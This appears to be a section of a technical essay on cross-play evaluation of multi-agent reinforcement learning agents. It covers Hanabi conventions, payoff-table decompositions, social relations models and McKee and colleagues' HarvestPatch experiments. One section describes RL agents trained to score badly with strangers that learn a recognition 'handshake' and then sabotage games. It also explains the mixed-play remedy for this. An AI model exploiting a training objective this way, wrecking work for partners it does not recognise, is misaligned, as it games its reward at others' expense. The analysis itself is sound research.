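The self-play scores are nearly identical, so they can't be used to predict the differences in cross-play. In one pair of SAD agents, the partners disagree about what a hint at the fifth colour means. The first agent uses it to mean, roughly, that it will discard its first card, while its partner takes it as a signal to play the second card. Other-Play eliminates codes that depend on a particular colour, but some other codes survive. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card", a rule that still works when the colours are shuffled.

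Excluding its worst model raises the cross-play score of SAD with the auxiliary task from 17.65 to 21.09, which would reduce its drop from self-play to about 12%. The twelve models also differ in network design, so not all of the gap is due to the random seed.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, a loss of 12.5%. With people it averaged 9.15, and 85% of its games ended early because the players had made too many mistakes. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75, and 45% of its games ended that way. The test was small, but the loss across seeds was clearly a poor guide to how badly the self-play agent would do with people.

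### Drivers with almost no gap

Agents trained in self-play don't always develop private conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, the drivers learn to imitate human drivers in one city, then practise by self-play on a map of another, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation policy. The researchers tested all 25 pairings of five seeds at many points in training. At one point, after a transfer from Boston to Singapore, the drivers reached their destinations 94.3% of the time both with partners from their own run and with partners from other runs. Across three such transfers, the two success rates never differed by more than about half a percentage point.

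The paper attributes the small gap to the shared starting point. All five runs begin with the same human-like habits, and the penalty keeps them close to those habits, so they have little opportunity to develop different conventions. That is plausible, but the task may also need little coordination. After training for Singapore, only 0.7% of attempts failed because of a collision, while 6.5% failed because the car ran out of time. Cross-play among drivers trained from scratch on the same maps would help separate the two explanations.

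The same drivers did worse when the other cars replayed recorded human journeys. Replayed cars don't react, so a merge that relies on another driver making room can fail. This is a harsh test, since real drivers do react, but it shows that drivers can work well with others trained by the same method from different seeds and do worse with a different kind of stranger.

### Where the loss misleads

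The score in each cell of the laser tag results counts tags by either side, so a total of 20 could mean that each player tagged the other ten times or that one player made all 20 tags. The fall from 30.44 to 20.03 therefore shows that strangers tag each other less, but not that they are worse competitors. They may aim less accurately, avoid each other better, or rarely meet. A player loses no points when it is hit, so two agents that trained together could raise their joint score by returning to the same places and trading hits. Testing these explanations would require each player's own score and probably recordings of the games.

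In a zero-sum game, the sum of the two players' scores can't be used to measure overfitting. If a win in chess is worth 1 point and a draw half a point, the scores add up to 1 in every cell, so D and O are both 1 and the loss is 0, however badly the agents have overfitted to their usual opponents. If the payoffs add up to 0 instead, the loss is undefined because it is 0 divided by 0.

Reporting a separate loss for each player helps in zero-sum games, but the percentages need careful reading. Suppose White averages 0.6 points against the Black player it trained with and 0.5 against others. Black then averages 0.4 and 0.5. White's loss is 17% and Black's is −25%, even though White loses the same 0.1 points that Black gains.

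Two agents that can't play the game at all can also look perfectly compatible, because they score about as badly with each other as with their own partners, which leaves no gap. The percentage loss also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 points to every payoff in the invented table would reduce the loss from 7.9% to 3.1% without changing the players' incentives.

The 7.9% is misleading because it could suggest that an agent's partner made little difference, and the separate rows do not support that. The diagonal of the invented table contains 8, 3 and 8, with a mean of 6.33. The other six cells have a mean of 5.83, and (6.33 − 5.83)/6.33 is 7.9%. Adding the two players' payoffs in each match gives the same percentage because it doubles both means.

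| Focal agent | With its own population | Average with the other two | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 8 | 5 | 37.5% |
| Greedy | 3 | 7 | −133% |
| Reciprocal | 8 | 5.5 | 31% |

Restrained and Reciprocal agents do much worse with strangers, while Greedy agents more than double their score, so the average barely changes. A small drop in the average score usually means that most pairings work in a common-payoff game, but in a mixed-motive game it can mean that some agents are gaining what others lose.

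### When strangers do better

Strangers can also outscore familiar partners when all players share one reward. Wang and colleagues mixed teams trained with different algorithms in a game where predators chase prey. Teams trained by independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent learns separately, scored 2.0 on average. Teams trained by value decomposition networks (VDN), which learn to split a team's value among its members, scored 14.3. Mixed teams scored 4.4, more than double the IQL teams' score but less than a third of the VDN teams'. That is 46% below the average of the IQL and VDN scores, a figure that obscures the IQL agents' gain and understates the VDN agents' loss.

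The diagonal may not measure play with familiar partners. Wang and colleagues also trained agents to join teams as the only newcomer, with teammates from five other algorithms. In a StarCraft II battle of ten soldiers against eleven, a team made up only of these newcomers scored 12.2 out of a possible 20, while mixed teams with agents from the five algorithms averaged 15.9. The proportional loss would be −30%, but the newcomers had trained with teammates from those algorithms and never with a whole team of their own kind, so the diagonal cell was the unfamiliar situation. The negative loss is therefore not evidence that they play better with strangers.

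A method from 2026 has to deal with such cases directly. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, group training partners by how well they play together, and then train one specialist to work with each group. For two runs A and B, they define similarity as

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)].

The numerator is the sum of the two cross-play scores, and the denominator is the sum of the two self-play scores. For a single pair of runs, this ratio equals O/D, or 1 − R, where R is the proportional loss. A ratio of 1 means that swapping partners does not lower the combined score.

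Ni and colleagues limit the score to between 0 and 1, because cross-play sometimes beats self-play and pushes it above 1. If two pairs both score 0 in self-play and in cross-play, the fraction is undefined, and they set the similarity to 1 because both pairs have failed at the task. These choices are reasonable for grouping partners in Overcooked, where the players share every reward and the groups only guide later training.

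The same rule would go wrong in a mixed-motive game. In the invented table, Restrained and Greedy have a similarity of (2 + 10)/(8 + 3) = 1.09, which is capped at 1. Restrained and Reciprocal also have a similarity of 16/16 = 1. The rule would therefore treat Greedy, which strips the patch, and Reciprocal, which leaves enough for it to regrow, as equally good matches for Restrained. Greedy and Reciprocal would be the least similar pair, at 7/11 = 0.64.

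### Agents that learn to sabotage strangers

Some researchers use the gap as a training target as well as a measurement, although this creates a new problem. They do so because an agent that should work with many strangers needs varied partners to practise with, and different seeds often don't provide enough variety. A large gap between two sets of agents seems to be good evidence that they play differently, so it should be possible to create variety by training each new pair to score well in self-play and badly in cross-play with the earlier pairs.

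*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) explains how agents exploit this target. The new pair can keep almost the same strategy as an earlier pair and add a recognition signal, called a handshake. In Overcooked, one cook might begin by putting a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same run picks it up, and the two then cook normally. A stranger leaves it there, and the first cook then ruins the game, perhaps by doing nothing for the rest of the episode.

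Training rewards this behaviour because a low cross-play score is part of the goal. The handshake takes a moment at most, and self-play does not penalise what agents do after a failed handshake, because partners from the same run never fail it. The resulting gap is large, but the agents may cook in nearly identical ways, so the gap does not show that their conventions differ.

Sarkar and colleagues' remedy is mixed-play. In these episodes, the actions up to a random moment come from a mixture of self-play and cross-play, and the agents don't learn from this part. From then on, the agent plays with its usual partner and earns the ordinary reward. A failed handshake no longer proves that the partner is a stranger for the rest of the game, so sabotage risks spoiling an episode in which cooperation pays. For a new pair of policies π, the complete training goal is to maximize

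self-play score − α × cross-play score + β × mixed-play score,

where the cross-play score comes from the earlier pair that works best with π, and α and β set the importance of the last two terms.

They tested different values of β in a game where two players stand on a line of five positions. Both must move every turn, and they earn a high reward for landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty, so this form of sabotage is easy to spot. The last column shows how the new agents did with a hand-written partner that tends to go left, a convention that the first pair handled poorly.

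| Weight of mixed-play (β) | Self-play | Cross-play with first pair | Cross-play games with a step off the line | With left-leaning partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

Agents trained without mixed-play have the widest gap between self-play and cross-play scores, about 2.0 points, and are the worst partners for the left-leaning player. When β, the weight on mixed-play, is 0.5, the gap is a little smaller, but the agents play perfectly with each other and are the best partners for the left-leaning player. Too much mixed-play weakens the pressure to differ from the first pair. With β at 1, the new agents played exactly like that pair in 24% of games.

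Mixed-play also helped when the agents' partners were people. Sarkar and colleagues trained Overcooked agents on partners produced with and without mixed-play, and 25 people played with the agents. In a kitchen where the cooks easily get in each other's way, the average scores were 3.68 with mixed-play and 2.48 without it. An agent trained by ordinary self-play scored 2.08.

But mixed-play doesn't always remove the sabotage. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, used a game in which two agents try to meet at one of four points, and leaving the area ends the game. They trained eight agents in turn with each method. On average, 59% of cross-play games ended early with plain cross-play minimization and 9% with mixed-play. With mixed-play, the first six agents never left the area, but the seventh ended 17.5% of its games this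 way and the eighth 57%. Sabotage may return as it gets harder to find a convention that differs from all the earlier ones.

Loo and colleagues reduced the average to 1.1% by simulating what would happen if the usual partner took over at any state reached in cross-play. Mixed-play tests only one such switch per episode, so it leaves more states in which agents can sabotage without penalty. The count covers only agents that leave the area, so it would not include an agent that spoils the game by standing still.

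Their results also show that a ratio can mislead when scores are close to zero. The agents from plain cross-play minimization averaged 2.12 in self-play and −130.65 in cross-play, a proportional loss of more than 6,000%. With mixed-play, the averages were 30.67 and −114.01, a loss of about 470%. Yet the gap in points is larger with mixed-play, at 144.68 compared with 132.77. Lanctot and colleagues defined their simple formula for games without negative rewards, and the difference in points is safer to report in other games.

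A researcher who finds a large gap can check for sabotage by borrowing the idea behind mixed-play. The agent plays with a stranger for a while, then its training partner replaces the stranger. If the two go back to cooperating, the stranger's different habits were probably the problem. If the agent keeps wrecking the game, it has probably learned to punish a failed handshake, although it may just be lost in a situation it never practised. Watching a few of the games should usually show which explanation is right.

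## Separating an agent's own effect from its partners' effect

One population's gains can cancel out another's losses in the average loss, so it helps to calculate a row effect and a column effect for each population. The model used earlier to calculate error bars for training runs can also separate these effects for whole populations.

### The additive split

Write M(i, j) for the payoff of a focal agent from population i with a partner from population j. The additive split is

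M(i, j) = μ + r(i) + c(j) + e(i, j).

The grand mean μ is the average of all cells. The row effect r(i) is the average of row i minus μ, and the column effect c(j) is the average of column j minus μ. The remainder e(i, j) is specific to the pair and measures how much better or worse i does with j than the other three terms predict.

In the invented table, the nine payoffs add up to 54, so the grand mean is 6. The row averages are 6, 5.67 and 6.33, and the column averages are 8.67, 2.67 and 6.67. The last three columns below show the remainders.

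| Population | Row effect | Column effect | With Restrained | With Greedy | With Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 0 | +2.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 | +1.33 |
| Greedy | −0.33 | −3.33 | +1.67 | +0.67 | −2.33 |
| Reciprocal | +0.33 | +0.67 | −1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |

On average, changing the focal agent's population shifts its payoff by at most 0.67 points, while changing its partner's population shifts it by up to 6. The squared deviations of the nine cells from the grand mean add up to 70. Column effects (the partner's population) account for 56 of this (80%), row effects (the focal agent's population) for 0.7 (1%), and remainders for 13.3 (19%).

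Yet the column effects do not change which population the focal agent should come from to get the highest payoff. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) call this part of a payoff "nonstrategic" in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*. Adding to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on the other players' choices does not change that player's incentives, so the game's equilibria stay the same, but it can change how good those equilibria are for everyone.

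For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, the grand mean is 2, the row effects are −0.5 for cooperating and +0.5 for defecting, the column effects are +1.5 and −1.5, and every remainder is zero. Defecting therefore raises a player's own payoff by 1 point and lowers the partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. If we subtract the column averages, a cooperator always gets −0.5 and a defector always gets +0.5. The incentive to defect is the same as before, but mutual defection is now the best outcome for both players, so the dilemma came entirely from the column effects. An agent that seeks only its own payoff has no reason to improve its column effect when its partners' policies are fixed.

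### Why the two effects are usually tied together

In a two-player game with interchangeable seats, when focal agent i earns M(i, j), its partner j earns M(j, i). *Decompositions of two player games* (2011) defines a game as symmetric when it has this property, meaning that one player's payoff matrix is the transpose of the other's (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped).

If the game is also zero-sum, M(i, j) = −M(j, i). The average of column j is then minus the average of row j, so c(j) = −r(j). The same holds if the payoffs add up to another constant, because the split subtracts the grand mean. In a common-payoff game, M(i, j) = M(j, i), so c(j) = r(j). In all these games, the row effects determine the column effects and the two account for equal amounts of the variation in the table, so the invented table's split of 1% and 80% would be impossible. Only a mixed-motive game can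 have a population that barely affects its own average score but greatly changes everyone else's.

In a common-payoff game, partners receive the same score, so separating one agent's contribution from its partner's also requires a measure of behaviour. *The Convention Gap* (2026), which reports cross-play among seven Hanabi agents, records both the score and the probability that each played card will fail, judged by the literal content of the hints. It attributes each probability to the agent that played the card. Four of the agents played only cards with a failure probability of zero, whoever their partner was. Another agent, Flawed, played cards with an average failure probability of 37% to 39% with four of its partners and 68% with a copy of itself. Flawed is clearly the one taking the risks, but how much risk it takes also depends on its partner.

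### The total and the margin

Every symmetric two-player table also splits into two others. One contains the average payoff in each match, and the other contains half the difference between the players:

S(i, j) = ½ [M(i, j) + M(j, i)] and A(i, j) = ½ [M(i, j) − M(j, i)].

S is the symmetric part of the table, and A is the antisymmetric part, which changes sign when the two players swap places. Their sum is M. When Restrained plays Greedy, the average payoff (S) is 6 and half the difference (A) is −4, so the Restrained agent earns 6 − 4 = 2 and the Greedy agent earns 6 + 4 = 10. Each cell below gives S first and A second.

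| Focal agent (row) / partner (column) | Restrained | Greedy | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 8, 0 | 6, −4 | 8, 0 |
| Greedy | 6, +4 | 3, 0 | 3.5, +0.5 |
| Reciprocal | 8, 0 | 3.5, −0.5 | 8, 0 |

Averaging across the rows explains why the row effects are so small. A population's row effect is the average payoff in its matches minus 6, plus its average edge over its partners. Its column effect is that same difference minus the edge.

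| Population | Average payoff in its matches, minus 6 | Average edge | Row effect | Column effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | +1.33 | −1.33 | 0 | +2.67 |
| Greedy | −1.83 | +1.50 | −0.33 | −3.33 |
| Reciprocal | +0.50 | −0.17 | +0.33 | +0.67 |

Greedy agents gain 1.50 points from their advantage over their partners, but they lower the average payoff in their matches by 1.83. These effects nearly cancel in the row effect, so a researcher who looked only at that number might conclude that greed hardly matters. The similarity score of Ni and colleagues uses only the symmetric part, which leaves out the advantage over partners, so it treated Greedy as a perfect match for Restrained.

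Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, apply the same split to any two-player game, including games in which the players have different roles. If A and B are the two players' payoff matrices, then

(A, B) = (½(A − B), ½(B − A)) + (½(A + B), ½(A + B)).

The first game on the right is zero-sum, and the second is a team game in which both players receive the same payoff. Kalai and Kalai call this split the cooperative-competitive, or "coco", decomposition. They use it to calculate what each player should receive if the two can make binding agreements and pay each other. That amount is the player's guaranteed value in the zero-sum game plus the best payoff in the team game.

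Their example has two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They earn the most together if the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport, for $600 and $80, an average of $340 each. In the zero-sum part, both do best by choosing the beach, which is worth $100 to the first vendor and −$100 to the second. The solution therefore gives them $440 and $240, which requires the first vendor to pay the second $160.

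In the invented game, the same calculation gives each player 8. The best average payoff is 8, and the zero-sum part is worth 0 because the seats are alike. Greedy never falls behind in the zero-sum part, so it is the safest choice there, but it has the lowest average in the team part. Agents in a cross-play table usually can't make binding agreements or pay each other, so Kalai and Kalai's solution doesn't predict what they will earn, though the decomposition still usefully describes their matches.

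The same trait can affect a pair's total and an agent's margin over its partner differently. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between language-model agents whose instructions came from competition entrants. Every agent negotiated with every other, and the researchers scored the value each agent claimed separately from the total value the pair created. In negotiations with several issues to trade off, agents with warmer instructions created more value and earned more for themselves, mainly because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned less than colder ones and warmth had no significant effect on the total, which suggests that warmer agents took a smaller share.

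*M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of language models in mixed-motive games, also measures the two separately. Its measures include the players' joint payoff as a share of the maximum and how often an agent takes advantage of a cooperative partner. It also reports the absolute gap between payoffs, which shows how unequal a match was but not which player earned more.

### One agent among many

The split into total and margin works because the cells (i, j) and (j, i) describe the same match from two sides. With more than two players, the two cells often describe different matches. McKee and colleagues, for example, put one focal agent among five partners in HarvestPatch and among seven in Traffic Navigation, so swapping the populations changed the mixture of agents in the match.

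Suppose that six agents share a patch. A Restrained agent earns 10 points minus 2 for each Greedy partner, and a Greedy agent earns 3 more than a Restrained agent would with the same partners. One Greedy agent among five Restrained ones earns 13, and one Restrained agent among five Greedy ones earns 0. Greedy agents outscore Restrained ones by 5 points in each match. The 13-point difference between the two scores above is larger because it compares agents from different matches, with different partners.

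| Match | Each Greedy agent earns | Each Restrained agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| One Greedy, five Restrained | 13 | 8 |
| One Restrained, five Greedy | 5 | 0 |

The real margin is 5 points in both matches. Averaging the two cells gives 6.5, which is neither the margin nor the average payoff in either match (8.8 in the first and 4.2 in the second). To find the margin, researchers have to record the partners' payoffs from the same match. McKee and colleagues' highest and lowest scores in HarvestPatch come from such a pair of cells. One is for a narrowly trained agent among five broadly trained ones, and the other is for a broadly trained agent among five narrowly trained ones, so the gap between the two scores is not a winning margin.

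The additive split is still valid in this design, but the column effect now comes from five agents and the row effect from one. In the six-player example, a Greedy focal agent earns 3 points more than a Restrained one, and replacing all five Restrained partners with Greedy ones lowers the focal agent's score by 10, an average of 2 points per partner. Comparing 10 with 3 directly would overstate each partner's influence.

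The problem doesn't arise in Capture the Flag because each population supplies a whole team. Swapping the populations gives the same contest, so the two win rates add up to 100% if a draw counts as half a win.

### The same analysis in psychology

Psychologists use a similar method, the social relations model, to study how people see and treat one another. *Social Relations Model* (Locke, 2016) introduces it with a team of four people in which A trusts B a great deal. This could be because everyone on the team is trusting, A trusts people in general, people in general trust B, or A trusts B in particular. These explanations correspond, in that order, to the grand mean, the row effect, the column effect and the remainder. Psychologists call the last three the actor, partner and relationship effects, and usually estimate them from a round robin, in which every member of a group rates or interacts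 with every other member.

*TripleR* (Schönbrodt, Back and Schmukle), which describes software for this analysis, reports typical results for how much people like each other. About 10–20% of the variation comes from the person doing the liking, about as much from the person being liked, 30–40% from the particular pair (the relationship effect), and the rest from measurement error. With only one measurement per pair, a researcher can't separate the relationship effect from measurement error. This is easy to fix for frozen policies, because the same two agents can play as many games as needed, but extra games don't replace extra training runs.

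The model also includes two correlations that help interpret a cross-play table. Generalized reciprocity is the correlation between actor and partner effects, for example whether people who like others are well liked. Dyadic reciprocity is the correlation between the two relationship effects in a pair, for example whether B especially likes A if A especially likes B. For payoffs in a symmetric zero-sum game, both correlations are −1 whenever the effects vary, and in a common-payoff game both are +1. In mixed-motive games, they can take any value between these extremes.

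The model normally treats the people in a group as a random sample, which is reasonable for training runs but not for three populations a researcher chose deliberately. For a random sample, the variance of the estimated effects is higher than the variance of the true effects, because each estimate also contains some of the variation specific to its pairs. In an example with six people, Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* corrects for this by reducing the variance of the actor effects from 1.772 to 1.306. The same correction matters for a table of training runs with large remainders.

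In research on language models, *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) also cites the social relations model as a reason to treat an agent's messages as dependent on its particular partner as well as its assigned role.

### When the additive split misleads

The row and column effects are a poor summary when most of the variation is specific to pairs. In rock-paper-scissors, every row and column effect is zero because each choice beats one other and loses to one other. The effects are also zero in the two-lever game, because pulling left works with half of the partners and pulling right works with the other half. A researcher who looked only at these effects would conclude that all the policies were alike.

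Large pair effects also occur among people. *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects* (Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, 2018) studied negotiations over how to divide a fixed amount of value. The study used twins because when the same two people negotiate repeatedly, the first round affects the next. One twin from each family negotiated with the others in a group, while their siblings held the same series of negotiations elsewhere. The pairing explained more of the variation in economic results than the negotiators' individual characteristics did. Individual characteristics explained more than twice as much of the variation in how negotiators felt about the outcome as the pairing did.

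When remainders are large, a row effect also depends heavily on which partners are in the table. Greedy's row effect is −0.33 in the invented table, but removing the Reciprocal population, which limits Greedy's gains, would raise it to +0.75 without any change in Greedy itself. Any ranking based on row averages has the same weakness, so the remainders should appear beside the effects.

Missing cells cause another problem. Many round robins leave out the diagonal, and then every population meets a different set of partners. In the invented table, Greedy then has the highest row average, partly because it is the only population that never has to play with a Greedy partner. For n populations with only the diagonal missing, the round-robin formula corrects for this:

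row effect = [(n − 1)² × row average + (n − 1) × column average − n(n − 1) × overall average] / [n(n − 2)].

All three averages exclude the diagonal. For Greedy, the row average is 7, the column average is 2.5 and the overall average is 5.83, which gives a row effect of −0.67. Restrained gets +1.00 and Reciprocal gets −0.33, so Greedy moves from first place to last. These estimates are very rough because there are only three populations, but they show how misleading raw averages can be.

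If other cells are missing too, a researcher can estimate the effects from the remaining cells. Schönbrodt and colleagues instead fill each gap with the average of its row and column means. This assumes that the missing pair has no relationship effect, so it understates pair-specific variation. The bias was small in their simulations, but they removed cells at random. A researcher who skips pairings because they seem bound to fail would probably introduce a larger bias.

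Scores with a fixed minimum or maximum can also break the additive pattern. In *The Convention Gap*, Flawed averaged 0.2 points across all its Hanabi games, while the other six agents averaged between 11.0 and 13.4. Because this is a common-payoff game, Flawed has the same large negative effect as a row and as a column. The additive split counts that effect twice when Flawed plays with a copy of itself and predicts a score of roughly −10, although the lowest possible score is zero. The remainder of about +10 arises because one Flawed agent already brings the score close to zero and a second can barely lower it, so it isn't evidence that two Flawed agents work well together.

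Advantages measured in win rates can't simply be added, because a win rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. If a strong player beats an average one 90% of the time, and the average player beats a weak one 90% of the time, each has an advantage of 40 percentage points over an even 50%. Adding both advantages to 50% predicts that the strong player will beat the weak one 130% of the time. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) avoids this by first converting each win rate p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. The two advantages are then 2.2 each, and their sum of 4.4 corresponds to a win rate of 98.8%.

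On the logit scale, the table of results is antisymmetric. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) explains that any such table is the sum of a part that comes from giving each player one rating and taking the differences, and a cyclic part, as in rock-paper-scissors. The cyclic part can be nonzero even when the players have a clear order of strength, because the sizes of their advantages may not add up. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games tend to have such an order without following the additive formula.

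## Agents trained on few or many environments, played against each other

An agent trained on only one map may do badly on a new one, just as an agent trained with only one partner may do badly with a stranger. McKee and colleagues studied the two problems together. They trained agents on few or many maps in the four games described in the first section, then put narrowly and broadly trained agents into the same match. Broad training mostly helped on unfamiliar maps. HarvestPatch looks like an exception, because the best score in its table came from an agent with the narrowest training.

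### The design

Each population trained on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels, or maps. Each agent trained in self-play, with copies of itself as all the other players. McKee and colleagues did ten training runs per condition (nine in Capture the Flag) and kept 100 other levels out of training.

Within a run, the training sets are nested, so the single level of the narrowest condition is also one of the 10 levels in the next condition, those 10 are among the 100, and so on. Every pair of populations could therefore play on that single level, which both had trained on, as well as on the held-out levels. In HarvestPatch, each agent trained for a billion steps, or about a million episodes, so an agent with 10,000 levels trained for only about 100 episodes on each.

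Different runs used different training sets, so two agents from different runs of the same condition generally share no training levels. The diagonal cells of the training-level tables therefore probably show agents playing with copies of themselves, while the other cells mix agents from separate runs.

One focal agent played with five partners in HarvestPatch, seven in Traffic Navigation and one in Overcooked. In Capture the Flag, two agents played against two others.

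### The four tables side by side

| Game | On the shared training level | On held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | Best: a 1-level agent among 10,000-level partners. Worst: the reverse | The same pattern |
| Traffic Navigation | All combinations do about equally well | Scores rise with the breadth of both the agent's and its partners' training |
| Overcooked | Best at 100 and 1,000 levels, and generally worse if just one cook trained on a single level | Scores rise with the breadth of both cooks' training |
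| Capture the Flag | Teams trained on 100 levels are strongest | Teams trained on more levels are stronger throughout |

In Overcooked, two cooks trained on the single shared level did fairly well there, perhaps because they were copies of one agent and shared its conventions.

In Capture the Flag, training on many environments made agents perform worse in familiar ones. McKee and colleagues summarised the win rates as Elo ratings, which express each population's strength as a single number.

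| Training levels | Elo on the training level | Elo on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

On the training level, the population trained on 100 levels has the highest rating. It is 121 points above the population trained on the most levels, which corresponds to winning about 67% of matches between them. On held-out levels, the population trained on 10,000 levels is only 20 points above the one trained on 1,000, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. Ratings are relative to the other populations in the same column, so the broadest population's higher rating on held-out levels (1369) than on the training level (1124) doesn't mean it plays better on unfamiliar levels.

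McKee and colleagues also scored each population with its own kind. The table gives the average reward per agent on held-out levels.

| Training levels | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 101.0 | 28.4 | 2.8 | 45.0 |
| 100 | 110.0 | 51.4 | 103.0 | 128.8 |
| 1,000 | 109.8 | 58.5 | 244.6 | 147.7 |
| 10,000 | 112.5 | 58.9 | 274.0 | 150.5 |

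Agents trained on one level of the cooking game can't cook at all in a new kitchen, but agents trained on one level of HarvestPatch still collect 86% as many apples as those trained on the most levels. Apple picking evidently transfers to new maps fairly easily, so the scores in the HarvestPatch table depend less on how well agents navigate than on how they affect one another's harvests.

Scores on the levels each population trained on are harder to compare. Agents trained on one HarvestPatch level averaged 152.4 on that level, while agents trained on the most levels averaged 114.6 on theirs. But the one-level average covers only ten maps, and its standard deviation across runs is 75.0. Some of those maps have many more apples than others, which may explain part of the gap.

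### Larger training populations

In a second experiment, McKee and colleagues trained agents on one level and varied how many learned together. They measured diversity as the chance that two agents drawn from a population would choose different actions in the same situation. As the population grew from one agent to eight, diversity rose from 0 to 0.49 in HarvestPatch, 0.18 in Traffic Navigation, 0.54 in Overcooked and 0.44 in Capture the Flag. The table shows how well the agents did in cross-play on their training level.

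| Agents trained together | HarvestPatch reward | Traffic Navigation reward | Overcooked reward | Capture the Flag Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191.6 | 56.8 | 199.5 | 751 |
| 2 | 190.5 | 55.7 | 263.6 | 936 |
| 4 | 186.7 | 57.5 | 281.1 | 1042 |
| 8 | 184.2 | 58.8 | 302.9 | 1123 |
| 16 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1145 |

Training with more partners helped in Overcooked (p = 0.008) and Capture the Flag, and adding the second agent brought the largest single gain in both. More partners made no detectable difference in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation. A lack of variety among the agents could explain the Traffic Navigation result, but it explains the HarvestPatch result less well, because HarvestPatch agents differed from one another nearly as much as Overcooked agents did.

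These null results are weak evidence that population size has no effect, because each rests on only five runs per population size. In HarvestPatch, the difference between one agent and eight is 7.4 apples, with a standard error of about 22 if the runs are treated as independent, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of 40 apples in either direction. Much of that noise probably comes from differences between the five maps. Every population size used the same maps, so comparing the conditions map by map, as in Sharma's method of pairing seeds, might reveal a smaller effect. The HarvestPatch figures also cover only the focal agents' own rewards, so they don't show whether agents from larger populations were better or worse for the agents they played with.

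### How HarvestPatch's apples grow back

Interpreting the HarvestPatch asymmetry requires knowing how apples regrow. They grow in separate patches, and at each step every missing apple has a chance of returning that depends on how many apples are left in its patch. The last column applies this rule to a patch with room for 25 apples.

| Apples left in the patch | Chance per step for each missing apple | Expected new apples per step |
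|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.115 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0.375 |
| 25 | none missing | 0 |

A patch produces apples fastest when exactly three are left. At that rate, it could yield about 550 apples over a 1,000-step episode, while stripping it immediately yields 25 and no more grow for the rest of the episode. A full patch doesn't produce apples either, so an agent that picks too few also reduces the harvest.

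The dilemma is sharpest when only one apple is left. A player can eat it for 1 point immediately, or leave it and wait about 42 steps on average for another to appear. Since anyone may take both apples, waiting benefits a player only if the others also hold back.

Players can also fire a short beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 50 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either player's score, but the target can't pick apples while removed.

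### Does narrow training transfer better?

In the HarvestPatch table, narrow training transfers better in the limited sense that the one-level agent earns more than the 10,000-level agent among both broad and one-level partners. The one-level agent's score among broad partners is the highest in the table, and the 10,000-level agent's score among one-level partners is the lowest.

Groups of a single kind show the opposite. On held-out levels, broad groups collected 112.5 apples per agent and narrow groups 96.9. If we combine these averages with the two extremes of the cross-play table, the scores run from highest to lowest as follows:

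1. a narrow agent among broad partners
2. a broad agent among broad partners
3. a narrow agent among narrow partners
4. a broad agent among narrow partners

This is the order of payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the invented table, with Greedy as the narrow agent and Restrained as the broad one, the matching payoffs are 10, 8, 3 and 2. Whatever narrow training does for the focal agent's own payoff, it lowers the payoffs of the agents that play with it.

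The evidence for this order is limited. The two kinds of group differ by 15.6 apples, only about twice the standard error of that difference, and McKee and colleagues report no significance test for the cross-play pattern.

### Three possible explanations

The experiment establishes the asymmetry on both familiar and unfamiliar levels, but McKee and colleagues did not test why it arises. The explanations below are inferences from the rules and from related experiments.

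**Exploited restraint.** Broad agents may have learned to leave some apples in each patch, while narrow agents may strip the patches. An agent that always trains on one map could learn a route that suits that map, while an agent trained on thousands of maps would need a general rule for when to stop picking. This explanation fits the Prisoner's Dilemma order well. The narrow agent could also strip a patch unintentionally, by failing to recognise when an unfamiliar patch is about to run out.

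Agents trained on many environments may leave apples for a faster newcomer only because they pick slowly. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents in a similar game moved at random early in training, and apples stayed plentiful. As the agents became better at picking, they emptied the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as they had early in training. The higher total in groups of broadly trained agents therefore doesn't prove restraint, because slow picking can also raise the total.

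This explanation is most plausible on the shared training level, which the narrow agent has learned thoroughly. It is less convincing on held-out levels, because the pattern still appears there even though the narrow agent has no such advantage.

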